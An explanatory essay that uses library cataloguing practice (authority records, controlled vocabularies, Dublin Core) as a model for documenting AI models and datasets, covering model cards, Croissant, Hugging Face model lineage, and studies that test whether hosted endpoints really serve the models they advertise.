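# Library authority files and controlled vocabularies as a model for documenting AI models and datasets

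## What libraries standardise and what AI documentation records

A library catalogue is a collection of records, each describing one thing the library holds, such as a book, map or recording. Many people write these records over many years, and the catalogue works only if the records are consistent. Librarians use three tools to keep them consistent: a list of fields that a record should have, lists of permitted terms for some of those fields, and a file that settles which name stands for each person, organisation or work. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now write descriptive records too. They publish a model card with an AI model to explain what the model is, how they trained and tested it, and what it is for. A datasheet answers standard questions about how a dataset was made, what it contains and how others should use it. Machine-learning researchers developed both formats and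 adopted very little of the librarians' system.

The study of how to record, organise and retrieve documents grew out of a glut of print. Paul Otlet, a Belgian lawyer, and his colleague Henri La Fontaine founded an international institute of bibliography in Brussels in 1895. *What is a “document”?* (Buckland, 1997) traces how European specialists then came to prefer the word "documentation" for the work of collecting, describing, copying and finding records, and how Otlet extended "document" to any object from which an observer can learn. In her 1951 manifesto *What Is Documentation?*, the French librarian Suzanne Briet defined a document as "a proof in support of a fact". In her best-known example, an antelope in the wild is not a document, but it becomes one once a zoo has caught it, catalogued it and put it on show. She called the catalogues themselves documents of a secondary degree,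 intermediaries between documents and the people who want to use them. A model card has the same secondary position, between a model and someone deciding whether to use it.

In 1876, the American librarian Charles Cutter listed what a catalogue should do, and the blog Librarianship Studies (2020) reproduces his list. A catalogue should let readers find a book if they know its author, title or subject, and see everything the library has by a given author, on a given subject or in a given kind of literature. It should also help them choose a book by its edition and character.

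Cutter's second aim requires the most consistency. A reader looking for one known book can usually get round a badly made record by trying the title when the author's name fails. But if two cataloguers enter an author under different names, a list of everything by that author will be incomplete, and the reader can't tell from the list that anything is missing. Finding every model trained on a dataset that turns out to contain private medical records requires the same kind of complete list.

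### Fields, terms and names

The novel *At Swim-Two-Birds*, which the Irish writer Brian O'Nolan published in 1939 under the name Flann O'Brien, illustrates all three tools.

An element set is an agreed list of fields for describing things. The best-known is Dublin Core. UKOLN, a British centre for digital library work, traces it to a 1995 meeting in Dublin, Ohio. Its designers wanted something simpler than MARC, the elaborate format used in library cataloguing systems, so that people who created web pages and other online material could describe their own work. The basic set has fifteen elements, including title, creator, date, subject and language. For the novel, Dublin Core gives the cataloguer a language field and a creator field. A list of fields alone does not settle whether the language should be entered as "English", "Eng." or "en".

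A controlled vocabulary closes that gap by listing permitted terms, with one preferred term for each concept and synonyms that point to it. For the language element, Dublin Core's maintainers refer cataloguers to outside lists of codes, one of which gives the novel's language as "eng", whatever the cataloguer would otherwise have written. For the type element, which records what kind of thing the item is, they supply their own list. Subjects need more elaborate lists because they have more synonyms. A vocabulary that prefers "motion pictures" will also include "films" and "movies", each pointing to the preferred term.

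The creator field needs an authority file, because a list of general terms can't identify who wrote a book. An authority file is a maintained collection of authority records that many catalogues share. Each record sets the preferred name of one person, body, work or subject, lists its other names and gives it an identifier. O'Nolan, for example, wrote as both Flann O'Brien and Myles na Gopaleen. The Library of Congress chose "O'Brien, Flann, 1911–1966" as his heading, the preferred form of his name in the catalogue, and a reader who looks under Myles na Gopaleen finds a pointer to that heading.

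Controlled vocabularies and authority files overlap for subjects, because libraries also keep preferred subject terms in authority records. They still require different work. A cataloguer filling in a type field has to understand what the permitted terms mean, while one filling in a creator field has to find out who the person is and whether the catalogue already lists them under another name.

The word "vocabulary" adds to the confusion. UKOLN notes that people who publish linked data often call Dublin Core a vocabulary, although it is a list of fields, and that a World Wide Web Consortium working group adopted the phrase "value vocabulary" in response. AI developers have inherited the looser usage, so a publisher that advertises a vocabulary for AI documentation may be offering only field names, with no control over what people write in the fields.

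### Where the AI records came from

Datasheets came first, proposed in a draft of *Datasheets for Datasets* that Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues circulated in March 2018. They argued that machine learning had no standard process for documenting datasets, so a developer could train or test a system on unsuitable data and discover the mismatch only when the system failed. Their examples include three commercial gender classifiers that were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong on as many as 33% of darker-skinned women. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a datasheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) counts more than fifty questions in their version, which cover the life of a dataset from the reasons for creating it to its maintenance.

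In library terms, a datasheet has an element set but neither of the other tools, and even the element set is not fixed. Gebru and colleagues expect dataset creators to leave out questions that do not apply and adapt others to their field. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They also say that a datasheet does not replace a scheme for classifying datasets or track provenance or versions, as a librarian might have hoped it would.

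Much of this looseness is deliberate. Gebru and colleagues want the questions to make creators think about what they are doing, ideally before they collect any data, so they oppose automating the sheet. A menu of fixed answers would make the sheets more uniform but would probably prompt less thought. Documentalists have long had this worry. Buckland quotes a 1942 warning from Frits Donker Duyvis, Otlet's successor as the leading figure in the international federation, that uniform outward form could leave the contents "characterless and impersonal". Donker Duyvis wanted standardisers to remove only variety that was really irrational.

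But free prose makes datasheets harder to compare. The analogy with electronics is also weaker here than it looks. International standards cover a capacitor's manufacturing conditions, operating characteristics and tests, and they are a large part of why buyers can compare different makers' figures. Gebru and colleagues describe those standards, but applied only the datasheet idea to datasets.

Model cards followed within the year. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of them at Google, posted *Model Cards for Model Reporting* in October 2018 and presented it at a conference on fairness in January 2019. They focused on the trained model, whereas Gebru and colleagues had focused on the data. People choosing a model had no way to learn for whom it worked badly, and its systematic errors came to light only after release, when the people affected reported them. Joy Buolamwini, for example,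 found as a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* proposes a record of one or two pages in nine sections, with test results broken down by factors such as age, sex and skin type, and by combinations of them. The record is meant to let readers compare candidate models, which is close to Cutter's third aim. The paper describes the sections as not exhaustive and lets card writers tailor them to the model and its audience.

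The paper includes two sample cards, one for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one for a program that scores how toxic a comment is. One team prepared both cards under the same nine headings, so they are a favourable test of how much shared headings can do. Even so, the smile detector is listed as a "Convolutional Neural Net" and the toxicity scorer as a "Convolutional Neural Network", two names for one kind of model. The first card lists researchers at Google and the University of Toronto as developers, and the second lists Jigsaw, at that time a sister company of Google, but neither card records the link between the two companies. Neither card gives a licence, although Mitchell and colleagues suggest including one under the first heading. A person reading the cards side by side would have no trouble with any of this, but a program searching for every convolutional network,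 or for every model from one corporate group, would fail. Thousands of cards written by unconnected teams will vary much more.

Model cards and datasheets each have an optional element set, but no controlled vocabulary or authority file. Model cards have spread anyway. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports more than 2,000 citations for each of the two proposals and the adoption of model cards on Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing models and datasets. This is evidence that researchers know the idea and that it is in use, but not that one card resembles another.

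Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing machine-learning datasets, was created to solve a more practical problem. *Croissant* (Benjelloun and Mattson 2024), the post that launched the format on 6 March 2024, describes practitioners losing time because every dataset arranges its files differently. Existing general formats for describing datasets were designed to help people find data and had no way to specify how a program should extract it or which part to keep for testing. MLCommons, an engineering consortium known for its benchmarks, convened a working group on the problem in 2023, according to the *Croissant Format Specification*, a page from DCMI, the body that maintains Dublin Core. The format the group produced lets a program locate a dataset's files, work out which column or folder holds what, and load the data. The research paper on the format, also titled *Croissant*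 (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues 2024), presents it partly as an answer to datasheets and similar documents, whose ordinary prose is hard for machines to process.

Croissant comes much closer to library practice. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), for version 1.1, requires a name, a description, a licence, a web address, a creator and a publication date, along with some technical declarations. Most of these fields come from schema.org, a general vocabulary that search engines already read on web pages.

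Croissant also has small controlled vocabularies. Developers usually divide a dataset into one part for training a model and others for checking it, and some label the first part "train" while others label it "training". A Croissant record can tie either label to a single identifier for the training portion, much as a library vocabulary leads from a synonym to the preferred term. Other fields are less controlled. MLCommons recommends, but does not require, that the licence field link to a known licence. Keywords may be free text or formally defined terms. A describer can also add terms from outside lists, such as the Data Use Ontology's codes for what users may do with a dataset, but MLCommons leaves it to whoever reads the file to interpret them.

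Croissant has no authority file. People describing a dataset can use identifiers from elsewhere, and several of MLCommons' examples point to Wikidata, a public database in which each entry has a permanent number. This is optional, and it helps only if everyone uses the same identifier. One sample record in the specification describes ImageNet-C, a version of the image collection ImageNet with deliberately corrupted pictures, and identifies the parent collection by the string "urn:dataset:ImageNet". Someone documenting another dataset derived from ImageNet would have to guess that string, because Croissant provides no shared file in which to look it up. Croissant also covers only datasets, so it does not standardise the names of models.

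Akhtar and colleagues reported over 400,000 datasets with Croissant descriptions in 2024, and MLCommons (2026) put the figure at 700,000 when it announced version 1.1. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face generate these records automatically for the datasets they hold, so the total reflects the decisions of a few platforms more than the habits of individual authors. Automation makes records uniform in the fields that software can fill, but someone still has to write down the facts that only a dataset's creator knows, such as who labelled the data and whether it contains personal information.

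### Five kinds of consistency, and accuracy

People can mean different things when they call a body of records consistent. Akhtar and colleagues define a vocabulary's consistency as freedom from contradiction in its definitions, but measure it by how closely several people's answers match when they describe the same dataset. Definitions could be free of contradiction and still lead people to give different answers. Five kinds of consistency matter for AI documentation, and a collection can have some without the others.

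1. The same fields: every record has a place for the same facts. An element set provides this, to the extent that people follow it. The two sample model cards have it at the level of headings and lose it in the details beneath.

2. The same name for the same thing: one developer, model or dataset goes by one preferred name or identifier throughout, and no two things share one. The second half is easy to overlook. The sample card for the toxicity scorer reports results for versions 1 and 5, and the first did much worse on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". A record that gave only the program's name would leave its reader unsure which of the two it described. This kind of consistency is the work of an authority file.

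3. The same term for the same fact: if two models are of the same type, or two datasets carry the same licence, their records use the same words for it. A controlled vocabulary provides the words. "Net" and "Network" are a small failure of this kind.

4. Agreement between the people filling in records: two people who describe the same item separately choose the same values. Librarians call this indexer agreement. Shared fields and terms make it easier, but they cannot guarantee it, because people still have to judge which term fits. The volunteers whom Akhtar and colleagues recruited commonly confused the creator of a dataset with its publisher, although they had definitions of both fields in front of them.

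5. Stable meaning over time: a field or term in an old record means what it means in a new one, or else somebody has documented the change. Dublin Core began with a single date element. Its maintainers later added narrower ones, so that a cataloguer could separate the date of issue from the date when an item became available. The older element remains valid, and a record that uses it may not reveal which date its author had in mind. MLCommons keeps the web identifiers of Croissant's terms unchanged from one version to the next. That protects the labels, though people can still drift in how they use them.

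A record is accurate if what it states is true of the thing it describes, which is separate from whether it is consistent with other records. The two sample cards describe the type of network inconsistently, but both descriptions are correct. Records can also be consistent and false, for example if a developer misstates what went into a training set and every platform copies the misstatement into the right field, using the approved term and the authorised name.

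An authorised name also does not have to be literally true. The Library of Congress heading for Flann O'Brien joins that pen name to the dates of Brian O'Nolan, the writer born in 1911 who used it. The heading works because every catalogue that uses the file enters him in the same way.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise cards enough to prevent misleading accounts of a model's results, and they also recommended outside audits and adversarial testing. Gebru and colleagues likewise wrote that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains. It is closer to testimony from the people who made the dataset, though the dataset itself could serve as proof by Briet's definition.

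Consistent records make conflicts easier to find. When two records give a dataset's licence in the same field, using terms from the same list, a program can detect that they disagree. Finding out which record is right still requires checking the licence itself or asking the people who granted it.

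## Deciding what a record describes and giving it one name

The Library of Congress' *Lovelace, Ralph Milbanke, Earl of, 1839-1906* (1997) is an ordinary name authority record, one of more than 8 million in the library's name file, according to Dublin Core's website. It describes a Victorian earl and son of the mathematician Ada Lovelace.

The name in the title is the heading, and the four variants below point to it. Two begin with "Milbanke", one begins with "King-Milbanke", and the last is a longer form beginning with "Lovelace". Without a shared heading, one library might file his books under M and another under L.

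The record then lists its sources. One is a 1921 edition of *Astarte*, the earl's book about Lord Byron, with "Ralph Milbanke, Earl of Lovelace" on the title page. On 3 April 1997 the cataloguer also searched a database shared by American research libraries and found a heading with all his forenames. A union catalogue of books from before 1956 had a similar heading. A note taken from Wikipedia in January 2021 explains the confusion over his name. He took the surname Milbanke by royal licence in 1861 and inherited the earldom only in 1893. The record also shows when it was created and when it was last revised, in August 2025. Its identifier, nr97012601, is part of its web address and does not depend on the wording of the heading.

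The heading uses the name on the title page, without the extra forenames found in the older catalogues. Library of Congress guidance is to use the form in which an author's name most commonly appears. A 2002 guide from the American Library Association says to use the majority form when usage varies. Under the same guide, cataloguers need only search the database for most names, unless the search fails to distinguish the person from someone else with the same name. An authority record therefore contains enough evidence to identify a person and very little biography.

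The names on a record may have nothing in common. The Library of Congress record for the Beatle *Harrison, George, 1943-2001* also lists "Wilbury, Nelson" and "L'Angelo Misterioso", two names he used on other people's albums or in other bands. Comparing spellings would not connect these names, so someone who knew they belonged to the same person had to write that down.

An authority file also has to distinguish people who share a name. The American novelist Winston Churchill was born in 1871, and the British statesman Winston Churchill in 1874. The Library of Congress puts dates in both headings and gives each man his own number, n50041186 for the novelist and n78085430 for the statesman. The National Diet Library's *Churchill, Winston, 1874-1965* (1997), the Japanese record for the statesman, cites his Library of Congress number, so a program can match the two records without comparing names.

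This separation can fail even when the heading is correct. SNAC is a shared database of the people and organisations behind archival collections. Its record headed *Churchill, Winston, 1871-1947* has the novelist's dates and describes him as an American writer. But it also lists "Churchill, Winston Leonard Spencer" among his names and includes the statesman's biography. A researcher relying on this record could easily mistake one man's letters for the other's.

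Automatic matching makes such mistakes more likely. The cooperative OCLC runs a catalogue shared by libraries worldwide, and its help page *Unqualified personal name headings* gives the example of Michael Hatfield, a French horn player. If a catalogue entry contains only his name, automatic matching links it to a different Michael Hatfield, because the right record also includes a birth year, 1936. OCLC's software therefore makes cataloguers choose the record by hand whenever a heading is only a name.

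Some older records cover several people because cataloguers lacked the facts to tell them apart. Princeton University Library's *Undifferentiated personal names* shows how to split a record shared by several people named Andrew Thomson. One gets the date 1755, and others get labels such as "Pastor" and "Writer on Camping". Each new record includes a note of the shared record it came from.

### What counts as one thing

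A cataloguer must decide how many things there are to name before a date or a label can help. Even for people, that decision requires a rule. The cataloguing code RDA, as quoted in Princeton University Library's *Personal names*, defines a person as "an individual or an identity established by an individual", alone or with others. Under that definition, a library could reasonably have given Nelson Wilbury a separate record.

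Books need a more elaborate rule, because "the same book" can mean several things. The International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA) published a model in 1998 that separates four levels, and it kept them when it revised the model in 2017. George Orwell's essay "Politics and the English Language" can illustrate them:

- The work is the essay as a distinct creation, whatever language someone reads it in. VIAF's *Orwell, George, 1903-1950*, from a service that links national authority files, gives the essay its own number at this level.
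- An expression is one realisation of the work in particular words. Orwell's English text is one expression, and the French translation that VIAF dates to 1982 is another.
- A manifestation is a publication of an expression, such as a paperback edition with a given publisher and year.
- An item is a single copy, such as the one on a library's shelf with a torn cover.

With these levels, a cataloguer can attach each fact to the level it describes. Orwell is the author of the work, the translator is responsible for one expression, and the torn cover matters only to the library that owns the item.

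Dublin Core has a simpler rule for the same purpose. Each description should cover one resource, which its maintainers call the one-to-one principle. Their stock example is a digital photograph of the *Mona Lisa*. The painting and the photograph get separate, linked records, because a single record would need both Leonardo and the photographer in the creator field and two dates five centuries apart in the date field.

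Writers of model cards can easily break the one-to-one principle. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, put two versions of the toxicity scorer on one card. A card for a whole family of models may include a test score that only the largest model achieved. Applying the principle to AI requires first deciding which objects are separate resources, and the IFLA levels partly help with that decision.

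| AI object | Nearest library level | Where the comparison breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Work | Developers often train the different sizes in a family separately, so a family can be more like a series of books |
| Version | Expression | A developer can replace the weights and keep the version name |
| Set of weights, saved as published files | Manifestation | The weights may be unusable without other files, such as the one that splits text into units for the model |
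| Compressed copy | Manifestation or expression | Most compression of models alters the numbers as well as the packaging |
| Hosted endpoint | None | The user never receives a copy, and the provider can change what runs behind the name |

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and a downloaded copy of them on one computer is an item in the library sense. Compressed copies are harder to classify. Developers commonly shrink a model by quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. This rounding changes the numbers, so the model will sometimes give different answers, and test results for the original may not hold for the quantised copy. Quantised copies should therefore have their own records, linked to the original. A copy in a zip archive does not need its own record, because it unpacks to exactly the same numbers.

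Librarians treat a revised text as a new expression of the same work, but a novel rewritten for the stage as a new work. There is no agreed way to draw this line for models that have been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on new data. A cataloguer can avoid the argument by giving every fine-tuned model its own record with a link to its parent. A merged model, which combines the weights of two or more models, needs a link to each parent.

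*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July 2026, defines a model as only its architecture and parameters (weights). This excludes filters that check the model's output, even if the developer always supplies them with the model. NIST explains that it found no principled basis for including some of these components and excluding others, and it asks reviewers for suggestions. The definition works for downloadable models. With hosted models, however, two companies can run the same model behind different filters, and a record of the model alone will not account for the difference their customers see.

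### Names and parents on Hugging Face

Each model on Hugging Face has a repository, a folder of files whose full name combines the owner's account name with a name the owner chose. No two repositories can have the same full name at once, so the platform provides half of what an authority file does. It doesn't provide the other half, a single name for each thing, because other users can upload copies of the same weights under their own accounts.

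Owners can also name the model theirs came from in a field called "base_model", and specify whether theirs is a fine-tuned model, a quantised one, a merge or an adapter (a small file of extra weights that works only with the base model). Hugging Face uses these entries to draw a family tree on each model's page. If an uploader leaves the field blank or names the wrong parent, the tree will be incomplete or wrong, and the platform has no cataloguing department to correct it.

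*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies that found poor naming and versioning. One of these, *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode and other researchers, 2025), examined 52,227 language models and counted 148 naming practices. It traced all these models back to just 299 base models. A more serious problem for a cataloguer is that about 41% of the changes to weight files did not appear in the version name or the documentation. This is like a publisher changing a book's text but keeping the old title page. A user who cites only the repository name may therefore be citing either the old weights or the new ones.

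The 2026 study surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 people who use such models in software on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Among those who answered the relevant questions, 48.8% of publishers called disclosure of the base model critical when choosing a model, compared with 25.0% of users. Only 27.9% of publishers and 31.4% of users traced a model's ancestry further back than its immediate parent. These figures are rough, because only about one in fourteen of the invited publishers and one in nineteen of the invited users took part. The sampling also had a small authority problem, since Ajibode and colleagues removed duplicate people only when usernames matched exactly, and someone with two accounts could have entered the pool twice.

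So most participants stop at the parent. That is reasonable for a developer in a hurry, but not for someone trying to find every model affected by a fault in a distant ancestor. They need an unbroken chain of records, because if one is missing, they can't trace the fault to the models below it.

Platforms also differ in whether they have a field for the parent model. Qin and Jiang (2025), in *Research on Metadata Standards for AI Models*, compared how six repositories described three families of language models: Llama, DeepSeek and Vicuna. For Llama and DeepSeek, five of the six used identical descriptions. The descriptions of Vicuna, which is less widely used, varied. Those on ModelScope and GitHub had a field for the model it was fine-tuned from. The template that Qin and Jiang give for OpenI and Hugging Face had no such field, and PaddlePaddle's description consisted mainly of instructions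 for downloading and running the model. Three families are too few for a general estimate, but the omission matters for Vicuna. Its developers built version 1.3 on Meta's first LLaMA model and version 1.5 on Llama 2, so a description that doesn't name the parent omits one of the main differences between the two versions.

### An authority record for Mistral 7B

The NIST draft has one firm rule on identity, which is that a record must give enough information for a reader to determine whether a given model is the one it describes. A library heading has to pass the same test. The rule is a good one because it sets a result and lets developers choose how to achieve it. But a developer could fill in every required field in the draft's default detailed set and still break the rule, for instance with a description that fits three versions equally well. Amironesei and Dunietz require a short description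 of the model and a version number for the document itself. They only recommend giving the model's name and, if outsiders can use the model, a version identifier. A cryptographic signature of the model file is optional, and so is the lineage, meaning the earlier models it derives from.

Mistral 7B, a language model that the French company Mistral AI released in September 2023, shows what a fuller record might contain. Mistral AI published the weights for anyone to download, first as a single archive and then on Hugging Face. An authority record for the original version could look like this:

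| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Preferred name | Mistral 7B v0.1 (base model) |
| Identifier | A number from a shared file, if one existed |
| Repository name | mistralai/Mistral-7B-v0.1 |
| Other names | Mistral-7B-v0.1; mistral-7B-v0.1.tar (the archive); "Mistral 7B", which people also use for later versions |
| Parent | None; Mistral AI trained it from scratch |
| Fine-tuned descendants, examples | mistralai/Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1; HuggingFaceH4/zephyr-7b-beta; teknium/OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B |
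| Compressed copies, example | TheBloke/Mistral-7B-v0.1-GGUF |
| File hash | MD5 of the archive: 37dab53973db2d56b2da0a033a15307f |
| Sources | Mistral AI's release announcement and download instructions; the Hugging Face repository |

The record has to list relationships because a descendant's name may not include its parent's. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B includes its parent's name without the version, but Zephyr-7b-beta doesn't include it at all, so a search for "Mistral" among model names would miss it, just as a search for "Harrison" would miss Nelson Wilbury. Each descendant's record should also link to its parent, because nobody can keep a complete list of descendants by hand.

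The bare name "Mistral 7B" is ambiguous in the same way as "Hatfield, Michael". Mistral AI later released versions 0.2 and 0.3, and it also publishes "Instruct" versions, fine-tuned to follow instructions. Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer, has moved the plain name "mistral" from one version to the next. A program that links every mention of "Mistral 7B" to the record above will often be wrong. OCLC's remedy would work here too. If the name has no version, a person should look at the evidence and either choose a record or leave the link out.

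The file hash has no real counterpart in an authority record for a person. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. If someone downloads the archive and computes a different value, the file is not the one Mistral AI published. How much a matching value proves depends on the method. MD5 is good enough to catch a damaged download, but an attacker can construct two different files with the same MD5 value. A cataloguer worried about tampering should add a hash from a stronger method such as SHA-256. A cryptographic signature also lets a reader check who vouched for the file.

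A hash identifies a single file rather than a model. The Hugging Face repository holds the weights in more than one file format, and each file has its own hash, even when two formats store the same numbers. In the IFLA model's terms, the hash identifies the manifestation, while most users care about the expression. A good record therefore lists the hash of each official file under one preferred name. If a user's file has an unlisted hash, its weights may be altered or just stored differently, and someone has to load the file and compare the numbers to find out.

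A fine-tuned model's record need not repeat everything in its parent's record. For datasets, the NIST draft suggests that developers who changed a dataset before training on it should point to the original dataset's record and document only the fields that differ. The same practice would suit models with thousands of descendants, provided that each descendant's record points to an exact version of its parent.

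### When the name belongs to a service

Many people use models without downloading them. They send text to an endpoint, a web address where a provider runs a model, and receive an answer, so they have no file from which to compute a hash. When Mistral AI opened its own hosted service in December 2023, it named one endpoint "mistral-tiny" and said that it "currently serves" version 0.2 of Mistral 7B Instruct. The name alone doesn't identify the model someone used, because it stood for a place in the price list and the company could put another model there later.

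Providers may also alter a model whose name sounds exact, by quantising it to save money or running it with faulty settings. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes how a customer could detect this from the answers alone. Language models usually pick words partly at random, so a single different answer doesn't show that the model was altered. The customer collects several answers to each of a set of prompts from the endpoint and a second batch by running the published weights, then tests whether the two batches could have come from the same source.

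Their best test needs a measure of how similar two answers are, and counting the positions at which they have the same character works. Let A be the average similarity between pairs of answers from the endpoint, B the average for pairs from the published weights, and C the average for pairs with one answer from each. The test statistic is A + B − 2C. If both batches come from the same model, all three averages should be about equal, so the statistic should be close to zero. If the models differ, answers resemble others from the same source more than those from the other source, and the statistic rises.

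With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test's median power (its chance of detecting a change) was 77.4% across a range of deliberate alterations. Gao and colleagues then applied it to commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Of 31 endpoints, 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. The name of an open model was therefore a poor guide to what a customer received, although a bug or an undisclosed setting, rather than cheating, could explain the differences. These results are weak evidence about the same providers now.

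Researchers soon turned to providers that might try to evade a test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends each prompt to the endpoint only once, so that the prompts look like ordinary traffic. The auditor generates many answers to the same prompt from the genuine weights, scores them along with the endpoint's answer, and notes where the endpoint's answer ranks. Over many prompts, a genuine endpoint's answers should fall evenly across the ranks, so clustering indicates that the endpoint differs in some way from the genuine model.

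A provider can still make detection hard by substituting a cheaper model for only some requests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of test against this and other tricks. Tests that relied on text alone had clear limits, and tests did better when the provider also disclosed the probabilities the model had assigned to its words, but many providers don't. The study also discusses specialised processors that can certify what they are running. These would provide something like a file hash for hosted models, though the customer would have to trust the processor's maker and the provider would have to agree to use it.

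All of these methods work best with open weights, because the auditor needs a genuine copy of the model for comparison. For closed models, the nearest substitute is the developer's official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used official services to check unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. It identified 17 resellers used across 187 academic papers and audited three of the resellers. The audit included fingerprint tests, which compare the pattern of a reseller's answers with patterns from known models. In about 46% of these tests, the answers did not match the advertised model. Some of the 187 papers may therefore attribute their findings to a model that the researchers never used, and anyone who copies those findings into that model's record will repeat the error.

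An endpoint should have its own record, separate from the record of the model that the provider says it runs. The endpoint's record needs the provider's name, the exact name of the service, the model and version the provider says it runs, and the dates on which that statement applied. If someone has tested the endpoint, the record should also give the method and date. Scores that researchers obtained through the endpoint belong in this record too, and should move to the model's record only when there is evidence that the endpoint runs that model.

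## Choosing the fields every record must have

A good name identifies the model a record describes, but a reader can find the licence, training data or test results only if the record has fields for them and someone has filled those fields in. There are two common ways to design a set of fields.

All fifteen Dublin Core elements are optional and repeatable, so a record with only a title is valid, and a report with three authors can have three creator fields. The alternative is to make some fields compulsory. Croissant does this, so a dataset description without a licence or creator does not conform to the format.

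Optional fields make a record easier to fill in, because whatever is unknown or tedious can be skipped. They also make records harder to compare, because a blank has several possible meanings. If a model's record has no licence field, the developer may have granted no licence, forgotten to mention it, or described it elsewhere in the record. A fixed set of required fields shifts the work back to the person filling in the record, and some of the fields may not suit the thing being described. *Is ‘quality’ metadata ‘shareable’ metadata?*, by Shreeves, Knutson and colleagues, describes a digitisation project whose museum partners did not always use the title element, preferring the description element, because an object such as a rock has no obvious title.

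### How cataloguers used an optional set

Libraries and archives have unintentionally tested the optional design on a large scale. In 2001 the Open Archives Initiative released a protocol that lets one computer collect, or harvest, catalogue records from many institutions. Every participating institution must offer its records in basic Dublin Core, even if its own catalogue uses a more elaborate format. Researchers could therefore count how often institutions used each element.

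*Unqualified Dublin Core usage in OAI‐PMH data providers* (Ward, 2004) looked at 100 registered providers, 82 of which had records to analyse. Five of the fifteen elements (creator, identifier, title, date and type) made up 71% of all use, compared with the third expected if all fifteen were used equally. At 54% of the 82 providers, creator and identifier accounted for about half of all use. These are shares of total use, so a paper with ten authors counts ten times towards creator, and you can't tell from them how many records lacked a given element.

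*Dublin Core Metadata Harvested Through OAI-PMH* (Jackson, Han and colleagues, 2008) has better data on that question. The University of Illinois team analysed 300,000 records that 35 American digital collections created between 2001 and 2006. Most of the records described images. The table shows how many collections used each element at least once.

| Element | What it records | Collections using it, out of 35 |
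|---|---|---|
| Title | The item's name | 35 |
| Identifier | A code or address for the item | 35 |
| Subject | What the item is about | 33 |
| Creator | Who was mainly responsible for making it | 32 |
| Type | The broad kind of thing it is, such as an image or software | 32 |
| Description | An account of the item, usually in prose | 31 |
| Date | A date in the item's history, usually its creation | 30 |
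| Publisher | Who made it available | 30 |
| Format | Its file format, medium or dimensions | 28 |
| Rights | Who holds rights in it and what others may do with it | 27 |
| Language | The language of its content | 26 |
| Relation | Another item connected with it | 23 |
| Contributor | Others who helped make it | 21 |
| Source | An item from which it derives | 20 |
| Coverage | The place or period its content concerns | 18 |

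A collection could use an element and still omit it from most of its records. Of the 35 collections, 32 used the creator element, but only 39% of records included it. Only 52% of records included a rights element. Title and identifier were the only elements that every collection used, so a reader searching all 35 at once could search only by title.

Jackson and colleagues checked whether records had the eight elements that earlier work had identified as most useful for searching: title, creator, subject, description, date, format, identifier and rights. The proportion of records with all eight fell as projects matured, although the team had hoped to find improvement. Cataloguers may have become more selective, focusing on what their own users needed. That would have made sense on their own websites but left less information for anyone combining the collections.

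Software appears to have had more effect than advice. In every collection that used the ready-made program CONTENTdm, at least half the records had all eight elements. Only 44.4% of the other collections reached that level. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the program's default template, which is based on Dublin Core, made the difference. The comparison can't prove this, since the institutions that bought the program may have differed in other ways, but a default template is easy to try.

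Shreeves and colleagues had already examined four such collections closely enough to find out why elements were missing. Between 43% and 100% of each collection's records lacked at least one of the same eight elements. In the collection with 43%, the incomplete records were nearly empty placeholders for single pages of longer documents, which the software had exported with everything else. In the collection with 100%, a set of 35 texts, no record had a subject or a description. Readers on the library's own site could search the full texts and more detailed records, but the export to basic Dublin Core omitted both. Both problems came from the export, so more thorough cataloguing would not have solved either.

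The same 35 records also lacked a date element, but they always gave the publication date at the end of the source element, so a short program could find every date and move it to the correct element. A different collection had scattered its dates among the date, title and coverage elements, which is much harder to repair. When someone combines records, it matters more that each fact is in a predictable place than that it is in the correct one.

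### What developers put in model cards

Hugging Face's guide for publishers, *Model Cards*, describes a card as a simple text file with some additional metadata. The guide lists topics that the card should cover, including intended uses and limitations, but the writer chooses the headings. In *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) counted 2,305,649 models on the platform on 22 December 2025, of which 753,881, about a third, had no card. Fourteen card files contained model weights, presumably uploaded under the wrong name.

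In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found 947 different section names in 100 Hugging Face model cards and the documentation for five prominent models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Information about using a model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and the licence under eight.

The total of 947 somewhat overstates the disorder, because some headings make sense for only one model. The smaller figures depend on how Mamirov and colleagues grouped the headings. They used fuzzy matching, which treats sufficiently similar text as equivalent, but they do not report how similar the headings had to be or whether anyone checked the groups by hand. A loose threshold might count "Use of synthetic data" as a usage heading, while a strict one might miss "Getting started". They also explain little about how they chose the 100 cards. The exact numbers therefore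 deserve little weight, though no reasonable regrouping would reduce 97 names to one or two.

Qin and Jiang found the same problem when they compared six formats that Google, the World Wide Web Consortium, IBM, Amazon, OpenAI and Hugging Face publish for others to follow. The formats use different names for the same information and arrange it in different hierarchies, and a single prose field often holds several facts.

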